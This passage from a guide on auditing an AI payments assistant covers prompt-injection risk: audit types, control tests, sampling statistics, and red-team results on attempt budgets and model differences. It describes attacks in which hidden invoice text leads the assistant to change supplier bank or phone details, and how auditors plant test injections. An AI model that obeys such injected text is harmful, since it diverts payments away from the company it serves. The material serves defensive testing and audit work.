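| Internal audit | Do our controls manage our main risks? | The company's own auditors, who should report to the board | Records, interviews and the auditors' tests | Attacks the auditors don't know how to write |
| SOC 2 report | Does this supplier have suitable controls, and did they operate? | An accounting firm paid by the supplier | Interviews, observation, documents and repeated procedures | Prompt attacks, if no listed control addresses them |
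| Management-system certification | Does the organisation have a working process for managing the risk? | A certification body paid by the organisation | Policies, risk assessments and interviews | How one application behaves |
| Penetration test | Can a skilled attacker break this application in the time allowed? | Specialists, usually from outside | Working attacks and the steps to repeat them | Whether controls worked during the rest of the year |
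| Red-teaming | Can an attacker reach a goal, such as diverting a payment, and does anyone notice? | Specialists, often without warning the defenders | A record of the attack and the response | Other goals, and attackers with more time |

Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* explains that a Type 1 SOC 2 report covers whether controls are suitably designed, and a Type 2 report covers whether they operated effectively. A customer should therefore ask for a Type 2 report. But the SOC 2 criteria aren't specific to AI, so even a Type 2 report may not include any prompt injection tests. KPMG expects the coming revision of the criteria to cover AI.

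The Institute of Internal Auditors has a framework for assessing how an organisation governs and controls AI. Its *AI Framework Support Tools* add questionnaires on audit coverage, risk management and board oversight. The answers can reveal that nobody has planned an audit of the payments assistant, but they can't show whether a prompt injection works.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) recommend that auditors confirm a customer doesn't rely only on its provider's audits, ask for reports of prompt injection tests, and check that the customer fixed what its red team found. Auditors should also inspect real examples, such as prompt templates and the tickets for recent changes.

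### A worked audit of the payments assistant

#### Inventory

The auditor first needs a complete list of the company's AI applications. COSO is a group of five accounting and finance bodies whose internal control framework many auditors use. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends recording each application's owner, purpose, data sources, model, version and importance. One sample entry is an invoice reader, rated moderately important, that extracts fields from suppliers' PDFs.

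That rating may suit a program that only reads invoices. The payments assistant can also change supplier records, so its entry should list every tool it can use, and its rating should depend on the tool that could do the most damage.

The inventory comes from the people under audit, so the auditor should compare it with records those people don't control, such as bills from model providers and the accounting system's list of service accounts. An account that can edit supplier records but isn't in the inventory is already a finding.

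#### Untrusted inputs and permissions

Next, the auditor lists everything an outsider can write that the assistant may read. For this assistant, that includes email bodies, the text, metadata and images in PDFs, and any supplier name or note copied into the accounting system. It also includes notes in the assistant's memory that draw on any of these.

Along with the inputs, the auditor lists what the assistant can do, based on tests of its account rather than on the design document. In a copy of the accounting system, the auditor uses the assistant's credentials to call each function directly, without the model. If a direct request to change bank details takes effect without approval, the control has failed, even if the auditor hasn't found a prompt that makes the assistant send that request. If the system rejects the request, that is strong evidence that the control works, because ordinary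 code enforces the rejection regardless of the invoice's wording.

#### Control design

The auditor then works through three attacks on paper, checking each against the controls: the hidden instruction, a forged note that the supplier has already confirmed the account, and an open but false claim that the supplier has changed banks. The phone call should stop all three, as long as the number on file is genuine. But if the assistant can edit a supplier's phone number without approval, an attacker could send one invoice to change the phone number and another to change the bank account, and then answer the employee's call.

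The employee's source of information matters as well. Under COSO's definition, management relies on AI when it uses an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a financial control works. An employee who approves a change after reading only the assistant's summary relies on AI in this sense, and the invoice that altered the tool call could also have altered the summary. COSO also wants the people who approve an AI system's output to be unable to change its settings. Someone who could do both could switch off the approval step and then use the assistant to commit fraud.

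By the end of this step, the auditor should have turned each control into a claim that a test can disprove:

| Claim | Evidence required | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inventory is complete | Inventory, service accounts, providers' bills | Match the three lists | An account or bill without an entry |
| The assistant can't change bank details alone | Permission settings and approval code | Request the change directly with the assistant's credentials | The change takes effect |
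| An employee rings the supplier before every change | Change log, approvals and phone records | Check every change for an approval; confirm a random sample with suppliers | An approval dated after the change, or a supplier who got no call |
| Every action has a full trace | Accounting log and stored traces | Follow sampled changes back to the original document | A missing record or a broken link |
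| The detector checks each document before the model reads it | Scores, thresholds, versions and times | Send test invoices in several formats | A document with no score, or a score that came too late |
| Staff act on alerts before the next payment run | Alert times and staff actions | Trigger an alert without warning | The alert is still open when the money leaves |
| Every new version gets a security test | Change log and test reports | Compare versions in the traces with those in the reports | A version in use that nobody tested |

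#### Tracing transactions from end to end

To test the traces, the auditor should choose transactions from the accounting system, because a sample drawn from the stored traces cannot reveal a change that has no trace. For each transaction, the auditor works back through the stages that Zhang and colleagues describe, from the changed record to the tool call, the prompt, the extracted text and the original email. The auditor then repeats the important checks by hand, for instance by extracting the PDF's text again and comparing it with the stored copy.

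The auditor should also trace some documents forwards, starting with invoices in the mailbox. This can reveal documents that the assistant read without leaving a record, which a sample of completed changes would miss.

Suppose the company made 1,000 changes to bank details last year. A short program can check whether all 1,000 have an approval dated before the change, but not whether the employee rang the supplier or just ticked the box. The auditor has to ask suppliers to find that out, and asking about all 1,000 changes would take too long.

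### How many clean results are enough?

If the employee skipped the call in a share p of all changes, the probability that n randomly chosen changes all turn out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the largest p that would still give a clean sample at least 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a defence has no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded. To support a claim that the rate is below 5%, the auditor needs 59 clean results. A defence that fails 5% of the time would pass 59 tests in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485, while 0.95⁵⁸ is slightly above 0.05.

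| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

If 59 suppliers all confirm that they got a call, the auditor can report with 95% confidence that the company skipped the call for fewer than 50 of its 1,000 changes. That limit may be too high when one false change can divert every later payment to a supplier. If one of the 59 got no call, the limit rises to about 80 changes. The auditor can't replace that supplier with another one and report a clean sample.

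The formula assumes that the trials are random and independent. If one careful employee handled all 59 changes in March, the result applies only to that employee in March. The auditor should use random numbers to choose changes from the whole year.

#### Why the formula fails against an attacker

An attacker chooses invoices deliberately rather than at random. Suppose that one wording in 10,000 gets past the defences. An auditor who tries 299 random wordings has a 97% chance of seeing no failures, and the formula then gives an upper bound of 1%. This bound is correct for random wordings, but an attacker who finds the one that works will use it every time.

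Even a fixed attack with a low success rate is dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Auditors can therefore use the sampling formula to measure how often staff follow a procedure, or how often one particular test invoice fools the assistant, but not to calculate the probability that a determined attacker will fail.

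### Planting harmless attacks

The auditor can test the defences by sending invoices that contain injections. The auditor needs written permission from someone with authority over the payment system, and a few people must know about the test so that they can stop it if it goes wrong.

The auditor should do most of the testing in a copy of the application that has the same model, prompts, tools and detector but can't send money. There the auditor can try to achieve the attacker's real goal, a changed account number. The auditor should run each attack many times, alongside a clean copy of the invoice.

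A smaller test in the live system shows whether the copy resembles the live system. The company sets up a fake supplier with a bank account that the company itself owns and blocks payments to it. The auditor emails an invoice from an outside address so that it takes the same route as any other. The hidden text might tell the assistant to put the code "TEST-7" in the invoice's comment field. If the code appears, an outsider's text has controlled a tool call. Its absence is less informative, because a model or detector may treat a harmless order differently from one about bank details. Afterwards, the company has to remove the fake supplier and any note the assistant saved to its memory.

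The result of a test can depend on how it defines a successful attack. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested three models in 21 simulated jobs, using a fixed program to decide whether each attack had worked. Their main criterion counted 108 successes in 945 trials, while a broader search of everything the models wrote found 152. In one job, guarding a confidential vendor assessment, Claude Opus 4.6 failed in none of 15 trials by the main criterion but in 11 by the broader search. Some of the extra cases only repeated words the attacker had supplied, so the broader count can't simply be taken as correct. For the payments assistant, the check should read the supplier's record and every attempted tool call, including those that a later safeguard blocked.

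#### Alerts and response times

A planted attack also tests the people who receive the alerts. Suppose a test invoice arrives at 10:00 and the detector raises an alert a minute later. An analyst opens the alert at 13:40 and suspends the assistant at 14:05, five minutes after the day's payments went out. In a real attack, the company would have lost the money even though the detector worked.

The auditor should therefore measure how long after the invoice arrives someone holds the payment, and check whether that is before the next payment run. Staff should also practise halting the assistant. In ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 3,400 people in auditing, security and related work, 56% didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and only 32% thought it could do so within an hour. These are respondents' opinions,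 and a drill would measure the actual time.

The auditor should also review a random sample of closed alerts, reading the original documents without seeing the analyst's decision. If analysts closed several clear attacks as harmless, the likely causes are poor training or too many false alarms.

### A result needs an attempt budget

"No attack succeeded" means little unless the report states how many attempts the attacker had. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, an attacking model could try up to 15 times to make another model break a rule. After each attempt, it read the reply and revised its attack. The target started each attempt afresh, with no memory of the earlier ones. These were the shares of 315 trials per target in which the attacker had succeeded by a given attempt:

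| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

An auditor who allowed one attempt per trial would have seen no failures in 315 trials with GPT-5.4, and could have reported a failure rate below 1%. With 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded in nearly one trial in ten. The rates were still rising when the experiment stopped at 15 to limit its cost, and a real attacker could keep trying. All three models are at least several months old, and newer ones may resist better, but the reason for stating the number of attempts allowed is the same.

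Much of the difference came from feedback. In a separate test on three of the jobs, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 trials. Attackers who also had 15 attempts but couldn't see this history never succeeded, though with only 36 trials their true success rate could still be nearly 10%. A criminal who emails invoices to the payments assistant may see no replies, which should help the company unless the criminal can buy a copy of the same assistant to practise on. The auditor should test attacks with and without feedback and report the results separately.

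The choice of attacking model matters as much. Across the three targets, Opus succeeded as the attacker in 53 of 315 trials and GPT-5.4 in only 17, so an auditor who used only GPT-5.4 would have found about a third as many failures. Pooling all three attackers uncovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best single attacker, though it took three times as many trials. Jain and colleagues add that attacking models refuse to try some strategies, so human testers are still necessary.

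A useful test report therefore states who attacked, what they knew, what they saw after each attempt, how many attempts they had for each goal, and which version of the application they attacked. With these details fixed, the auditor can use the sampling formula again by counting each whole search as one trial. If 59 independent searches of up to 50 attempts each all fail, the auditor can claim that this kind of attacker succeeds within 50 attempts less than 5% of the time. That could take 2,950 attempts, which is practical for software but far too many for human testers.

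### Why the test must be repeated

A test result applies only to the version of the application that the auditor tested. In one task set up by Jain and colleagues, a model read invoices and ordered new stock, and an attacker tried to make it order more than 10,000 of an item. The attacker failed in all 45 trials against the three leading models. In another run, where the small open model gpt-oss-20b played both attacker and target, the attack succeeded in 44 of 50 trials. A company that passed an audit and then switched to the smaller model to save money could become vulnerable to the same attack.

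The software around the model matters too. In a competition where every team used gpt-oss-20b, between 5.7% and 32.2% of attacks succeeded, depending on how each team had built its defence. An auditor should therefore test the finished application rather than rely on the model's published score.

Changing the prompt can fix one weakness without fixing another. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the model to distrust later additions that contradicted the main text. Attacks in which an author forged better review scores for a paper fell from 13 successes in 45 trials to none, but attacks that extracted a previous user's password stayed at 18 in 45. The same paragraph could also make a payments assistant ignore a genuine correction at the end of an invoice, so any retest after a prompt change should include harmless documents.

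Replaying old attacks isn't enough to retest a system. Jain and colleagues replayed the saved text of 62 successful attacks, which worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had beaten but in only 12% of trials against the other two models. If a company replaces its model and replays last year's attacks, most will probably fail even if the new model is just as weak, because the attacker wrote them for the old one. The auditor therefore needs to search for new attacks against the new model. A successful attack can also fail on a second try when nobody has fixed anything, as happened in the other 33% of trials against the original model. To confirm a fix, the auditor should run the saved attack many times both before and after it.

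COSO wants companies to reassess the risk before significant changes take effect, including changes by suppliers. For the payments assistant, that means testing again before any change to the model, system prompt, tools, permissions, document reader, detector or thresholds. A provider may update a model without telling its customers, so the company also needs to run a small set of tests every day and a full test at regular intervals.

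### From findings to decisions

For each finding, the auditor should record what they expected, what happened, what caused it and how much it could cost. For example, the auditor expected that only an employee could edit a supplier's phone number, but the assistant changed it in a direct test because its role gave it the same permissions as a clerk. An attacker could use this to defeat the phone check and divert all payments meant for that supplier. The rating should depend more on this possible loss than on the number of successful test attacks.

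The company also needs to decide in advance what it will tolerate. COSO suggests that companies may set separate limits for error rates, data leaks and other qualities instead of using a single pass or fail. The limit for unapproved changes to bank details should be zero, because ordinary code can enforce it. An auditor can't reasonably demand that a detector catch every attack, but the company can set a maximum time for responding to its alerts.

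If the remaining risk is too high, the company could let the assistant read invoices but remove its permission to edit suppliers, instead of continuing to search for a better detector. David C writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

### What to ask a detector vendor

Vendors usually have test results, but those results may not apply to the buyer's documents. A buyer should ask for the following before signing a contract:

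- **False alarms on the buyer's own traffic.** The vendor should agree to a month's trial without blocking, and report the number of alerts for each type of document.
- **The threshold.** The buyer needs to know its value, how the vendor chose it, who can change it, and how many attacks and false alarms to expect at neighbouring values.
- **The test data.** The vendor should say where the attacks and harmless texts came from, how old they are, which languages and file types they include, and whether any of them, or near copies, were in the training data.
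- **Adaptive testing.** The report should give the attacker's budget, knowledge and feedback, and the results after each number of attempts.
- **Changes and failures.** The contract should require notice before each update, and state what the application does with a document when the detector is offline or the document is too long for it.

If a vendor's test produces no false alarms on 500 harmless documents, the true false-alarm rate could still be 0.6% by the 3/n rule, which would mean 1,500 false alarms a year for a company that processes 250,000 invoices annually.

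Shire and Kim found that the published scores of two ready-made injection detectors came from private test sets that outsiders couldn't verify. Their own benchmark is public, and its contents are fixed so that everyone can run the same test. But it uses only single messages in English from an attacker who never adapts, so a good score wouldn't show whether a detector can stop an attacker who does.

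The buyer should also be careful about who reads the vendor's answers. In another of Jain and colleagues' simulated jobs, a model rated a vendor's security, and the attacker wrote one questionnaire answer. The attacker got Gemini 2.5 Pro to give a passing score in seven of 15 trials.

### Do audits just reward paperwork?

In *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable*, Singh (2026) argues for testing how a system behaves under stress instead of reviewing its policies. Singh imagines an AI assistant that has all the right certificates and passes a security review, but weeks later an employee extracts its system prompt in a casual conversation.

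The way companies buy audits adds to the problem. A customer often asks for a SOC 2 report because a contract requires one, and the supplier chooses and pays the firm that writes it. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, Terry O'Brien of the compliance firm Schellman describes cheap reports that are identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with the firms that write these reports, but a buyer can check O'Brien's claim by comparing a few of them.

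IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence and sending its customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputes this and attributes the similarities between its reports to standard industry templates. Whether or not the allegations are true, a customer that only collects certificates would have trouble telling an honest report from a false one.

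The objection is strongest against evidence that the company under audit can produce itself, such as policies, screenshots and questionnaire answers. Several of the tests above don't depend on such evidence, so a company can't pass them by writing better documents. The auditor can call the assistant's tools directly, choose transactions from the accounting system, ask suppliers whether anyone rang them, and time the response to an attack that the security staff didn't expect.

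The auditor still needs a written rule about who may change bank details to tell whether a change was allowed, and traces to find out how it happened. COSO describes the aim as "traceability, not paperwork", with enough documentation to show what was tested, who approved it and when it changed.

Behavioural tests can become a formality too. A company could hire testers who use weak attacks, allow them three attempts and advertise the clean result, or it could train its detector on the auditor's published examples. To prevent this, the auditor should set the number of attempts, write new attacks for each audit and keep some of them secret until the test. The auditor should also report to the board or the customer, so the team that built the assistant can't remove an unfavourable result from the report.
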